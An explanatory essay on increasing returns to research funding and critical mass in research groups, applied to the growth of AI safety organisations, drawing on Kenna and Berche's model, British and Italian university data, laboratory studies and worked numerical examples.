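# Increasing returns to research funding and critical mass in AI safety organisations

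## What are increasing returns to research funding, and what could cause them?

A research organisation has increasing returns to funding when each further dollar produces more useful research than the one before, and diminishing returns when each further dollar produces less. A related idea, critical mass, is that a research group below a certain size will be unviable or will get much less done per person than a larger one. Economists developed the terminology of returns to describe firms, while governments and universities have long used the term "critical mass" in managing research departments.

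Both ideas bear on a choice AI safety funders now face. Suppose an organisation is a few years old, has eight researchers and plans to grow to twenty. A funder can pay for the expansion, keep the organisation at its present size, or start a new group elsewhere. The organisation's record shows what it achieved with past funding. It would achieve more with the next million than with the last if its returns are increasing, and less if they are diminishing.

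AI safety organisations study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, researches robustness and deception in AI systems, and also runs workshops and a shared office in Berkeley. Its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, with money from several foundations and research funds.

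Philanthropists pay for much of this work. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to AI safety are on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. For the same year, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey built partly on best guesses, estimates about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Manifund lists funding stages for a single organisation ranging from $200,000 to more than $200 million under *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for people to found new AI safety organisations.

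### Returns functions

A returns function is the relation between the money an organisation gets in a period and the useful research it produces. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) takes the period to be a calendar year, and credits to that year's money all the results it brings about, including those that arrive later. Write the function as R(x), where x is the money. Two measures follow from it:

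- The average return is R(x)/x, total research divided by total money spent.
- The marginal return is the slope of R at x, the extra research that the next dollar produces.

On a graph of research output against funding, returns are increasing where the curve gets steeper (convex) and diminishing where it gets flatter (concave). The curve is S-shaped when returns increase at low funding and diminish at high funding.

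The average return rises when the marginal return is above it and falls when the marginal return is below it, just as a student's average mark rises after a better-than-average exam. On a smooth S-shaped curve, the marginal return therefore peaks first, where the curve stops bending upwards. The average keeps rising for a while because the next dollar achieves less than the one before it but still more than the average dollar so far. Over that stretch, the organisation has diminishing returns and a rising average, so a funder who looks only at output per dollar will mistake diminishing returns for increasing ones.

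Most writing on charity assumes diminishing returns at every level of funding, with good reason. If an organisation takes its most cost-effective opportunities first, it must spend later money on worse ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism describes two common formulas. In the logarithmic one, every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of output, so the next dollar at $4 million achieves half of what it would at $2 million. In the other, output grows as a root of the budget. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once offered the intuition that giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. In a root function that fits those numbers, the marginal return falls by four fifths with every tenfold increase in money. Karnofsky meant the remark to apply only near the level of funding then under discussion, so extrapolating it to an organisation's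 first dollar would be a mistake.

*Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, responds to a claim the organisation had often heard treated as obvious, that a charity's fifth employee would achieve less than its fourth. It argues that economies of scale compete with diminishing returns in every organisation, and usually outweigh them in small ones. Output per unit of input first rises, then falls as the organisation nears the limit of its market and becomes bureaucratic, so total output follows an S-shaped curve. 80,000 Hours guesses that diminishing returns set in after hundreds of staff rather than a handful.

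Its main example was Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. It then had five staff and about 1,000 pledges, the number of pledges had roughly doubled in 2014, and the cost of each new member was falling. The example is weaker than it looks, because a falling cost per member shows that the average return is rising, which can happen even if each additional dollar achieves no more than the last. Giving What We Can had also reached perhaps one in ten thousand of the people who might join. A research group has no obvious equivalent to this large pool of potential members, so the example gives little idea of the point at which such a group's returns would start to fall.

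### Fixed costs, thresholds and critical mass

A fixed cost is spending that an organisation must make before any research is done, however many researchers it has, such as the cost of registration, accounts, a director and a lease. The essay *Concave and convex altruism* gives the example of a photographer who has to travel to an office and set up the equipment before taking any pictures. Each picture then takes the same effort, but the average effort per picture, including travel and setup, falls as more are taken. If the fixed cost is F and each dollar after it buys k units of research, a budget of x dollars, where x is greater than F, produces k(x − F) units. The average return, k(1 − F/x), rises towards k as the budget grows, but the marginal return rises only once, from zero to k at F, and is constant after that. Fixed costs are therefore a reason to give a new organisation either enough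 money to get started or none, but not a reason to expect an organisation that has already paid them to do more with its next dollar than with its last.

Some projects yield nothing, or almost nothing, until their funding reaches a threshold, at which point they yield everything. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the example of a campaign on a yes-or-no decision, and notes that many projects are lumpy: a zoo would rather have a whole lion or a whole zebra than half of each. A research example would be an experiment that needs a month on a large computing cluster and gives no answer after three weeks. Thresholds do not by themselves make an organisation's returns increase as it grows. A director with five lumpy projects to choose from will start with the one she expects to yield the most per dollar, then move to the next best. As funding grows, output therefore stays flat before each jump,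 and each project adds less per dollar than the one before.

Returns can increase smoothly rather than in a jump, with the tenth researcher adding somewhat more than the ninth and the eleventh somewhat more than the tenth. This pattern matters most for enlarging an existing organisation, because current output per dollar understates the return on further funding. It is also the hardest to detect, because from year to year it looks much like improvement with experience.

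Critical mass is a claim about the number of people in a group, while the other terms concern money. Kenna and Berche complained in *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) that the notion had long been around without a proper definition. They had already tried to define it with a mathematical model of group size and quality in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010). Sociologists use the phrase differently. In Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira's *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, it refers to a set of unusually committed people within a larger population, who may make the initial contributions to a joint effort and so draw in everyone else.

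"Critical mass" can refer to two different claims about a research organisation. The first is that a group of three may collapse when a single member leaves, which implies nothing about how productive the group is until then. The second is that people in small groups get less done per head than people in larger ones. If that is true, and extra staff cost no more than existing staff, growth brings increasing returns over some range. A survey which finds that large groups do better work cannot establish the second claim on its own, because good groups also find it easier to raise money and hire.

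### Why an uncertain threshold looks like a smooth curve

A funder rarely knows where a threshold lies, and this uncertainty changes how expected output rises with grant size. Suppose an experiment will produce 100 units of useful research if its budget reaches some threshold, and nothing otherwise. The funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the threshold is $1 million, 20% that it is $2 million, 40% that it is $3 million, 20% that it is $4 million and 10% that it is $5 million. The expected output of a grant is 100 units times the chance that the grant is large enough. Grants of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million therefore have expected outputs of 10, 30, 70, 90 and 100 units, so each successive million adds 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 units.

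That is an S-shaped curve, but it describes the funder's knowledge, and the experiment itself still has a jump in it. If a firm quotation for the computing shows that the threshold is $4 million, the smooth curve is replaced by a single jump at that amount, and a $3 million grant that seemed to have a 70% chance of success is now worth nothing. For this reason, spending a few days finding out the true cost of a lumpy project can be worth more than a good deal of extra money.

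The S-shape depends on the funder knowing roughly how much the project will cost. *Concave and convex altruism* says only that the curve will "perhaps" be S-shaped, and Carl Shulman points out in a comment on the essay that uncertainty about costs tends to produce diminishing returns in expectation. Suppose the funder knows only that the threshold is between $1 million and $16 million, and thinks it equally likely to fall within each doubling. Going from $1 million to $2 million buys a 25% chance of success. The next 25% costs $2 million, the one after that $4 million and the last $8 million. Expected returns therefore diminish above the first million, even though the project's threshold is just as sharp. The Centre for Effective Altruism similarly holds that organisations' true returns often increase over some intervals, but that the returns a donor should expect normally diminish.

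Averaging over uncertainty also smooths the upper end of the curve. Charities often speak of a funding gap, an amount beyond which further money would do little or no good. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) illustrates the smoothing with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The foundation can carry out only a limited number of distributions in a year, but a donor does not know the limit, so the expected value of a donation declines gradually as it becomes more likely that the limit has been reached.

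### The short run and the long run

In economics, the short run is the period in which a firm can change some of its inputs but not others. For a research organisation, staff is usually the input that is slow to change. *Concave and convex altruism* applies the distinction between the short run and the long run to charities. If a project's funding doubles while its team stays the same, its output will probably less than double. Once the project has used the money to hire more people, its output may double. Returns therefore diminish more steeply in the short run than in the long run.

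Coefficient Giving makes the same argument, saying that organisations need calendar time to expand, hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years. Organisations' growth plans give some idea of the delay. FAR.AI planned to take about a year to double its research staff. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, aims to have 40 to 80 staff after two years.

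An organisation that receives money before it can hire can still put some of it to use. It can build reserves, which reduce the next year's need for donations and free senior staff from some of their fundraising. It can also build capacity, for instance by paying for recruiters and managers who make later hiring possible. The Centre for Effective Altruism gives both as reasons why returns seldom drop to zero at the limit of what a charity can do in one year. However, the benefit of reserves is largely that they free other donors' money for other causes later, so it is not evidence that the organisation itself would do more.

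Returns also depend on whether the organisation expected the money. A surprise gift of $200,000 will tend to go to the best item that missed the budget, and a series of such gifts will produce diminishing returns year after year. A promise of $2 million a year for three years lets the director sign a lease, recruit a senior scientist and start a project too large for any single gift, even if surprise gifts would have added up to the same total. A funder who has only made small grants to an organisation has in effect seen only its short-run returns, which are weak evidence that it could not use more money.

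### Proposed causes of increasing returns

The most commonly mentioned cause is shared fixed costs. 80,000 Hours lists fundraising drives, general operations and annual evaluations as tasks that take about as long for ten staff as for five, so new staff can spend a larger share of their time on the organisation's real work. As in the photographer example, sharing fixed costs raises the average return but does not change the marginal return once the organisation is running.

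Specialisation affects the return on additional funding. In a one-person organisation, the same person does the research, keeps the accounts and writes to donors. A larger organisation can hire somebody for each job. If a new engineer or operations manager frees up two days of a researcher's week, the researcher produces more for the same salary.

The exchange of ideas between researchers could have a stronger effect, because the number of possible conversations grows faster than the number of people. Resolution gives this as a core reason for building one large organisation. Its example combines singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The first might show when in training to intervene, and the second might show what behaviour to aim for. Resolution's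 founders add that groups in separate organisations might share ideas every six months, which would allow very few exchanges if superintelligent AI is only a few years away.

Some research requires a minimum level of spending. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold their most advanced models from outside groups that have not invested heavily in security, and expects automated research to need large amounts of computing. A secure facility costs much the same whether two projects use it or ten. Such spending resembles a fixed cost, but it can also act as a threshold, because an organisation that cannot meet the security standard gets no access to the models.

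Reputation may attract staff and donors. 80,000 Hours observes that an idea with 1,000 supporters seems less odd than the same idea with ten, so it is easier to spread. Resolution hopes that its senior scientists' reputations will attract theorists, and that one large organisation will find it easier to raise money than several small ones. It has had some success raising money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant of $108 million, with another $52 million to follow if hiring goes well and the computing is needed. One stated purpose of the money is "a critical mass of world-class researchers".

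Resolution's arguments are its founders' reasons for their own plan, and the organisation has not yet had time to produce the research that would test them. When a large organisation's reputation attracts a donor who would otherwise have funded a smaller one, or a scientist who would otherwise have worked there, its own output goes up but the field's may not. Resolution's founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may be recruiting the same people who would otherwise found new groups. They also write that they would like to offset the advantage large organisations have in raising money. Exchange between researchers does add to the field when two people solve a problem together that neither would have solved alone.

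### Forces in the other direction

The most obvious factor working against increasing returns is that organisations fund their best projects first. A director who has already funded the three most promising ideas must put the next million into the fourth.

A second limit is the supply of top talent, which Coefficient Giving calls the bottleneck to progress in AI safety. An organisation that doubles in a year may have to accept weaker candidates or raise salaries, and raising existing staff's pay costs money without adding a researcher. Higher pay may still be worth it if it keeps someone who would have left for an AI company, and Coefficient Giving's scaling plans include larger salary budgets to compete for such people.

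Coordination also takes up more time as an organisation grows. Adding staff creates more possible conversations, which makes exchange valuable, but it also creates more meetings. Beyond some size, staff know too little about each other's work for the conversations to be very useful. Resolution's founders credit small teams with research focus, opinionated leadership, distinct cultures and low coordination overhead. To keep these, they plan to divide the organisation into research areas whose directors have wide control over hiring and direction. If the research areas are very independent, Resolution will have spread its fixed costs over more people but lost some of the exchange that was the main reason for its size. Coefficient Giving says it does not think every organisation should scale.

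### An invented organisation

In a made-up example of how these forces combine, an organisation has fixed costs of $0.5 million a year, and each researcher costs a further $0.25 million. One unit of output is the research one person would do alone in a year. With up to twelve researchers, each pair adds a further 0.1 units by exchanging ideas. Since n researchers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, total output is n + 0.05n(n − 1). Beyond twelve, there are no further gains from exchange and the best projects are taken, so each new researcher adds 0.8 units.

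| Researchers | Cost per year ($M) | Output | Average output per $1M | Marginal output per $1M (next researcher) | Average output per $1M if every researcher added exactly 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Average output per million dollars peaks at 5.3 units, when the organisation has twelve researchers. Each new researcher up to the twelfth adds more output than the one before, and each one after that adds less than the average. An extra $1 million pays for four more researchers at any size. It adds 6.2 units of output to an organisation with four researchers, 7.8 to one with eight, and 3.2 to one with twelve.

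The last column leaves out both the exchange of ideas and the later decline, so only the fixed cost can change the average. The average still rises steadily from 2.0 to 3.6, although each additional researcher always adds 4 units per million. Up to twelve researchers, output per dollar therefore rises in both versions of the organisation, but growth makes the next dollar more productive only in the version where researchers exchange ideas.

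The organisation's average output per million dollars can understate or overstate what the next grant would achieve. At four researchers, it has averaged 3.1 units per million, so a funder with an alternative that reliably yields 4 might turn it down, even though its next researcher would yield 5.6 per million. At twelve, it has the highest average in the table, but its next researcher would yield 3.2. These are long-run figures, which assume the organisation has had time to hire staff with the money. If the eight-person organisation received $1 million too late in the year to hire anyone, the formula would give no extra output that year, compared with 7.8 extra units in a year when the four new researchers were working.

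The shift at twelve researchers is abrupt because the example assumes that the gains from exchange stop all at once. If they faded slowly, there would be a range of sizes in which each new researcher added less than the last but average output still rose. The number twelve is also an assumption, and it greatly affects how much output extra funding buys. If a second organisation were identical except that its gains from exchange ran out at six researchers, the two would have the same budget and output at four researchers, and a funder could not tell them apart from their accounts. A further $2 million a year, enough to bring either of them to twelve researchers, would buy 14.0 units of output from the first and 7.7 from the second.

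## Is there a critical mass for a research group?

The most detailed attempt to estimate critical mass is by Kenna and Berche, who modelled research groups the way physicists model large numbers of interacting particles. They estimate two group sizes for each discipline. Quality per person rises steadily as a group grows towards the upper critical mass, Nc, and much more slowly or not at all after that. The critical mass, Nk, is half of Nc, and they describe groups below it as vulnerable to extinction. In applied mathematics, Nk is about six people and Nc about twelve.

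The derivation shows that Nk has less to do with survival than its name suggests. This matters because a funder who took these figures at face value would see a strong reason to help a six-person organisation grow, and much less reason to enlarge one of twenty.

### How the model works

Suppose a group has *N* researchers, who each contribute an average of *a* units of research strength. *a* covers everything that affects a person's work apart from colleagues in the group, such as talent, equipment, teaching duties and the university's reputation. If the researchers had no effect on each other, the group's total strength *S* would be *aN*. Its quality *s*, which Kenna and Berche define as strength per person, would be *a* at every size.

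They then add b units for each pair of people who communicate. With N(N − 1)/2 pairs, total strength becomes

S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2.

The second term grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Dividing by N gives quality per person, (a − b/2) + (b/2)N, which rises linearly with N. The invented organisation whose gains from exchange ran out at twelve researchers follows this formula with a = 1 and b = 0.1.

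Nc is the largest number of colleagues with whom a person can talk usefully. A group that outgrows it splits into subgroups. Members still gain from everyone in their own subgroup, and the subgroups may gain a little from each other, but the number of useful colleagues per person stops growing. *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015) likens Nc to the Dunbar number, the limit of about 150 stable social relationships that Robin Dunbar inferred from the brain and group sizes of primates. The paper gives much lower limits for researchers, from four or fewer in pure mathematics to about 49 in one estimate for computer science.

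On a graph of quality against size, the model therefore gives two straight lines that meet at Nc:

- s = a1 + b1N for groups up to Nc
- s = a2 + b2N for groups above Nc, where b2 is smaller than b1 and may be zero

Kenna and Berche find Nk by asking where one more researcher would add the most to the discipline as a whole. A group's total strength is its quality times its size, or a1N + b1N² below Nc. The slope of that curve, a1 + 2b1N, is what another researcher adds. It is greater than the group's quality per person because a newcomer contributes work and also improves everyone else's. The slope for a large group is a2 + 2b2N. The two slopes are equal at Nk = (a2 − a1)/[2(b1 − b2)]. The quality lines meet at Nc = (a2 − a1)/(b1 − b2), which is twice as large, so Nk = Nc/2.

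### A worked example

Let a1 be 20, b1 be 4 and Nc be 12.5, and let quality stay flat at 70 in any larger group.

| Group size | Quality per person | Total strength | Strength added per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 96 | 44 |
| 6.25 (Nk) | 45 | 281 | 70 |
| 12 | 68 | 816 | 116 |
| 20 | 70 | 1,400 | 70 |

The last column is the slope of the strength curve at each size, so strictly it applies to a small fraction of a post. A ministry with one post to give would gain more by giving it to the group of twenty than to the group of three, because the slope is 70 rather than 44, and more still by giving it to the group of twelve. The critical mass is 6.25 because the slope at that size is the same as at twenty.

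The value of another researcher rises by 8 with every person who joins, from the first to the twelfth, so the group of three has increasing returns just as a group of nine does. Nk, at 6.25 people, is only the size at which a group starts to beat a large rival for the next post, and nothing changes inside the group when it passes that size. The change comes at Nc, where the value of another researcher drops from 120 to 70 because newcomers no longer improve everybody else's work.

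The comparison also depends on how many people join at once, so a subcritical group can be a poor place for one extra researcher but a good place for ten. In Kenna and Berche's formula, M new researchers add more to the smaller group than to a large one if the smaller group's size is above Nk − M/2. Their critical mass, Nk, is the special case in which M is close to zero. For the group of three in the example, the gains are equal if 6.5 people join together. If ten join, they add about 81 units each, compared with 70 in a large group.

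*The extensive nature of group quality* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) applies the same reasoning to moving existing staff. With the numbers above, moving three people from a group of thirty to a group of eight raises the two groups' combined strength by 78. Moving them to a group of three instead lowers the combined strength by 42. Merging the group of three into the group of thirty would raise their combined strength by 114, because everyone would then work in a group larger than Nc.

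### What the British data show

The data come from the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels of experts graded the research British universities submitted in each subject. Kenna and Berche turned the grades into a quality score using the weights the English funding council applied when distributing money. World-leading research counted fully, internationally excellent research three sevenths as much and internationally recognised research one seventh, while lower grades counted for nothing. A group whose work was all world-leading would score 100. "Group" here means the staff a university submitted in a subject, whether from one department or several.

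In applied mathematics, 45 universities submitted groups of one to 80 people. In *Statistics of statisticians*, fitted quality rises by about 2.5 points for each extra member up to the break, and by about 0.4 points after it. The table gives the critical masses Kenna and Berche calculated for selected disciplines. A low P-value in the last column means that such a large change of slope would be unlikely if the true relationship were a single straight line.

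| Discipline | Groups | Critical mass, Nk | Variation in quality explained | P-value for a change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 74% | below 0.001 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 53% | 0.003 |
| Chemistry | 31 | 18.1 ± 6.4 | 62% | 0.206 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 28% | 0.006 |
| Economics and econometrics | 35 | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 59% | 0.091 |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 50% | below 0.001 |
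| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or less | 29% | no change found |
| Computer science, first fit | 81 | 24.6 ± 5.0 | 45% | 0.007 |
| Computer science, second fit | 81 | 16.3 ± 4.3 | 43% | 0.014 |
| Computer science, third fit | 81 | 5.6 ± 2.4 | 41% | 0.252 |

Some of the differences between disciplines make sense. Experimental physicists share equipment, whereas pure mathematicians usually publish alone or in pairs. The pure mathematics data showed no break, so Kenna and Berche inferred that even the smallest group submitted, with four members, was already large. They left out engineering because they could see no clear pattern in its data.

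Computer science is the closest of these disciplines to most technical AI safety research, but the model is least helpful there. Three different breaks fitted the same 81 groups about equally well. An organisation with eight researchers would be safely above the lowest estimate of the critical mass, but only a third of the highest. Kenna and Berche think computer science is several disciplines, each with its own habits of work. That is plausible, but they did not test it by dividing the groups by type of research.

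### Survival and sudden jumps

The assessment covered only groups that existed in 2008, and Kenna and Berche had no records of which groups later closed. They base their claim about extinction on the comparison of marginal gains. If a government always put new posts where they added the most, groups below Nk would never get any and might eventually disappear, but that would result from the government's policy. A small group with a loyal funder could carry on indefinitely.

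They do offer some indirect evidence on survival. The smallest chemistry group in the assessment had ten members, which they take as a sign that most smaller groups had already died out. They also cite a study of co-authorship in condensed matter physics that found that teams above and below about twenty members differed in how long they lasted. Twenty is close to their upper critical mass for physics, 25, and well above their critical mass of 13, so the study does little to support the idea that groups are in danger below Nk.

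Berche and colleagues found no group size in their data at which research quality jumps, although they say university managers often believe that good research is possible only above some threshold. They call the transition at the critical mass "barely noticeable", and some small groups did better than much larger ones. A funder therefore cannot tell from an organisation's recent output whether it has reached critical mass.

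### Two lines or a curve?

The break at Nc is less secure than the P-values suggest, because they rule out a single straight line but not a smooth curve. *Statistics of statisticians* reports that in applied mathematics, the two lines explained 74.2% of the variation in quality and a logarithmic curve explained 72.8%. In statistics and operational research, a cubic curve fitted slightly better than the two lines, and the authors could not rule out a single straight line even after removing a joint submission by two Edinburgh universities. They prefer the two-line model because they have an explanation for it and know of no way to get a critical mass from the other curves.

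The choice of curve affects which group should get a new post. On the two fitted lines for applied mathematics, another researcher adds about 65 units of strength to a group of twelve and 42 to a group of thirteen. On the logarithmic curve, the same researcher adds about 45 to a group of twelve and 62 to a group of forty, and the gain keeps rising with size. On that curve, new posts should always go to the largest group. Kenna and Berche warn that without a break their rule would eventually leave only one group.

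Even the two lines give weaker support for medium-sized groups than the worked example does, because quality in applied mathematics keeps rising above Nc, by 0.4 points per member. Another researcher therefore adds about 64 units to a group of forty, almost as much as to a group of twelve. The rule that Nk is half of Nc is exact only when quality is flat above Nc, but it is a good approximation in physics, where the slope above Nc is only 0.05.

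### Do good groups simply grow?

Good groups in Britain probably had a strong tendency to attract staff and money, because funding depended on assessment results and a university that did well in one round had more to spend on hiring before the next. Prestige could also link size to quality, if well-known universities have both larger departments and better applicants.

Kenna and Berche reply that if success made groups grow, quality should rise with size up to the maximum possible score, but it levels off well before that. They add in *The extensive nature of group quality* that the break appears in subjects as different as archaeology and philosophy, whose assessors are unlikely to share a bias towards large groups. They accept that success may cause some growth but consider it a secondary effect.

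The reply assumes that success produces growth at the same rate at every size, which may not be true. A strong small group may double after a good assessment, while the size of a department of sixty may depend mostly on how many students it teaches. Quality would then rise with size among small groups and level off among large ones, even if colleagues never helped each other. The break is evidence against one simple version of the argument that good groups grow, but it does not show that adding people improves a group's work.

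*Sorting and agglomeration economies in French economics departments* (Bosquet and Combes, 2017) provides a better test by following the same academic economists over time. Department size was related to some measures of their publications, but not after controlling for lasting differences between individuals. On those measures, large departments seem to have looked productive because of who worked in them. Having colleagues in the same specialism did make a difference, but that is separate from department size.

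Kenna's own university, Coventry, acted on the model. *Two cultures* (Kenna, 2020) describes how Coventry submitted seven applied mathematicians to the 2008 assessment, scored below average and then agreed to hire more to reach critical mass. In the 2014 assessment, 87% of its mathematics papers received one of the top two grades, placing it twelfth out of 53 universities. The improvement is hard to attribute to size, because more than fifteen people contributed to the research but managers submitted only nine to improve the university's ranking. Choosing whom to submit can raise a score by itself. It also means that the group sizes in the data may differ from those of the groups that did the work.

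Kenna also points out that the theory assumes every interaction between colleagues is positive. Rivalry or the theft of ideas would make some pair terms negative, so a group could get worse as it grows. The average value of a pair across British universities is therefore a poor guide to an organisation whose staff do not trust each other.

The model also measures gains per person rather than per unit of money, so a funder's best choice depends on what new staff cost. In the worked example, expanding a group from three people to twelve adds 80 units per new post, compared with 70 for a large group. If the small group has to pay 25% more to recruit them, it gains only 64 units for the cost of an ordinary post, and the money would achieve more in the large group. Larger groups may also have more equipment per person, in which case part of their higher quality comes from separate spending on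 equipment.

### Evidence from Italian universities

Italy comes closer to a test in which good groups cannot grow because of their success. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2012) covers about 39,500 scientists in 183 fields at 77 universities between 2004 and 2008. For most of that time, the Italian government based universities' core funding on their size and activities, with almost no reward for good research. Universities hired through public examinations and paid salaries on national scales without regard to merit, and the law set the same teaching load for everyone. A successful group therefore had little means of gaining more posts or better pay.

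The funding system also makes the findings about staff numbers relevant to funding. Larger groups received more of the other inputs in proportion to their staff, so the authors argue that returns to the number of staff in Italy are practically the same as returns to scale, meaning the returns when all inputs grow together.

The study measured a group's productivity as the citations its papers received, divided by its number of researchers. It adjusted citations for each paper's year and subject, and credited each group according to its share of the authors. In 59 of the 183 fields, top scientists or scientists whose work had no impact were concentrated in groups of a particular size, so any link between size and productivity might only reflect where those scientists worked. Of the other 124 fields, 106 showed no significant link and 18 showed productivity rising with size. Those 18 were scattered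 across disciplines, from organic chemistry to veterinary medicine. Including the 59 fields would have raised the number to 41, so more than half of the apparent cases of increasing returns could have another explanation.

Abramo and colleagues conclude that most fields have constant returns, but their test was blunt. They divided the universities in each field into small and large groups, and into less and more productive ones, then checked whether the two divisions matched. No field had more than sixty universities, so the test could easily miss a modest effect. They classed organic chemistry as having increasing returns, with 15 of 24 large groups in the more productive half, and numerical analysis as having constant returns, with 13 of 23.

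The eighteen positive results are also more suggestive than they first appear, because all of them favoured large groups. The authors accepted results at the 10% significance level, so if size never mattered, about twelve of the 124 fields would have passed by chance, and roughly half of those would have favoured small groups. Weak increasing returns may therefore exist in more fields than the test could identify, though they are probably not as steep as the left-hand line in Kenna and Berche's graphs.

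The two studies disagree about groups of much the same size. The average Italian field had about 216 scientists. If they were spread over 35 to 48 universities, as in the study's example fields, each group had four to six members. In most disciplines, Kenna and Berche would expect quality to rise steeply with size among groups that small. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies defined a group. Italian fields are narrow, and an organic chemist can talk to the inorganic chemists down the corridor, who count as a different group. One study also used expert judgements and the other used citations. But the relationship between size and performance is much weaker in Italy, where success could least affect a group's size, as one would expect if much of the British pattern came from good groups growing.

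### Laboratories, institutes and teams

Many studies of group size have counted papers per person, and most have found that larger groups do no better. Abramo and colleagues describe a study by Seglen and Aksnes of 180 Norwegian microbiology groups, in which articles per person did not depend on group size. They also report that one team found publications per person rose with department size at American universities, at a diminishing rate, but that other researchers later found no reliable effect in the same data.

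Research institutes resemble an independent nonprofit more than universities do, because they have no students to teach. *Exploring size and agglomeration effects on public research productivity* (Bonaccorsi and Daraio, 2005) examined the institutes of Italy's National Research Council and of INSERM, the French public body for biomedical research. Governments had been merging institutes in the belief that larger ones would be more productive, but the study's data did not support this belief. The study did not adjust for how often researchers in different fields publish, so it could have missed an effect of size if large institutes tend to work in fields where researchers publish less.

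Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, studied a smaller unit, the laboratory run by one senior scientist. They asked heads of British biology laboratories how many people they employed or supervised, and counted the papers each laboratory had published in five years. The 398 laboratories they analysed had 7.3 members on average, including the head. Doubling a laboratory's size raised its output of papers by only about half, which the paper calls diminishing returns.

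Their further analysis, however, suggests that the marginal return is constant. The results fit a straight line in which the head accounts for about 10 papers in five years and each other member adds 1.9. A laboratory with four other members would publish about 3.5 papers per person in that time, and one with nine would publish 2.7. Output per person falls because the head's contribution is averaged over more people. The analysis also directly tests the pair term in Kenna and Berche's model, which would make the line bend upwards. Allowing for a bend did not significantly improve the fit.

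Whether returns to spending in these laboratories are increasing, constant or diminishing depends on how much the head costs relative to the other members. Cook and colleagues calculate that papers rise in proportion to spending if each other member costs a fifth as much as the head, and that returns are increasing if each costs a tenth as much. They think British heads cost less than five times as much as their junior staff, which would mean diminishing returns, so they recommend funding more laboratories. They warn that hiring more heads would probably lower their average quality. Laboratory size explained less than a fifth of the variation in the number of papers. Only a minority of the 2,849 scientists they contacted replied.

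Whether critical mass matters for an AI safety organisation depends largely on who the new staff would be. Adding junior researchers under one experienced lead resembles the growth of a laboratory, where Cook and colleagues found no gain from interaction. If the organisation instead hired several leads with their own ideas, its growth would be more like that of a university group, where Kenna and Berche's model might be right.

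Extra people raise a group's total output, even if output per person stays the same. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) studied why academics at prestigious American universities publish more. According to a summary in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), it compared pairs of mid-career researchers, one of whom moved to a university with more funded students and postdocs and the other to one with fewer. Prestigious universities had more of this labour, which led to larger groups and more papers. Physics World reports that academics wrote about the same number of papers without junior staff, however prestigious their university. This is good evidence that researchers with more help publish more, but not that larger groups publish more per person.

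Newer studies with very large samples concern the number of authors on a paper. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) covers about 1.5 million papers written in response to crises. Impact rose logarithmically with the number of authors, so each extra author was associated with a smaller gain. The gains diminished faster in some crises than in others. *Synergy, not size* (2025) fits a curve that weighs the benefits of a larger team against the growing effort of organising it. It finds a best team size in some disciplines, including physics, history and philosophy, and only where the benefits are strong enough relative to that effort. Neither result sets a limit on the size of an organisation, because a director with forty researchers can put them in eight teams of five and may still gain from what the teams learn from each other.

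### Critical mass as a policy

Officials and lobbyists have used the idea of critical mass for purposes that the research does not support. The Russell Group, which represents large British research universities, is among those who cited Kenna's work, according to *Changing research policy*, Coventry University's account of the work's influence. The Russell Group's report described the study as evidence of minimum and maximum thresholds for group size, but Kenna and Berche had recommended supporting medium-sized groups ahead of large ones. The physics section of the French body that assesses academics used the idea more carefully; its president said that it had begun to take the size of a researcher's group into account.

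The Soviet Union had the same argument several times. Harrison (2009), in *Does High-Quality Research Require "Critical Mass"?*, describes how officials funded aircraft engine research in the 1930s and 1940s. They began by sharing money among many designers because they could not tell whose ideas would work. Funded projects tended to get more money whatever their results, since an official who cancelled one had nothing to show for what had been spent. Costs grew until the leadership lost patience, decided that money had been spread over too many small projects, and ordered officials to concentrate it on a few large ones.

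The large projects then behaved like monopolies, with rising costs and falling output. Officials had also closed some of the wrong projects, partly because some designers were better at lobbying than at research. Eventually the case for competition became popular again and the cycle restarted. Harrison does not claim to know whether critical mass exists, or how large it would be. He blames the cycle on the lack of any good test, in a market or a bureaucracy, of what research is worth. Without such a test, neither side could prove the other wrong.

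## Do researchers do better work when gathered together?

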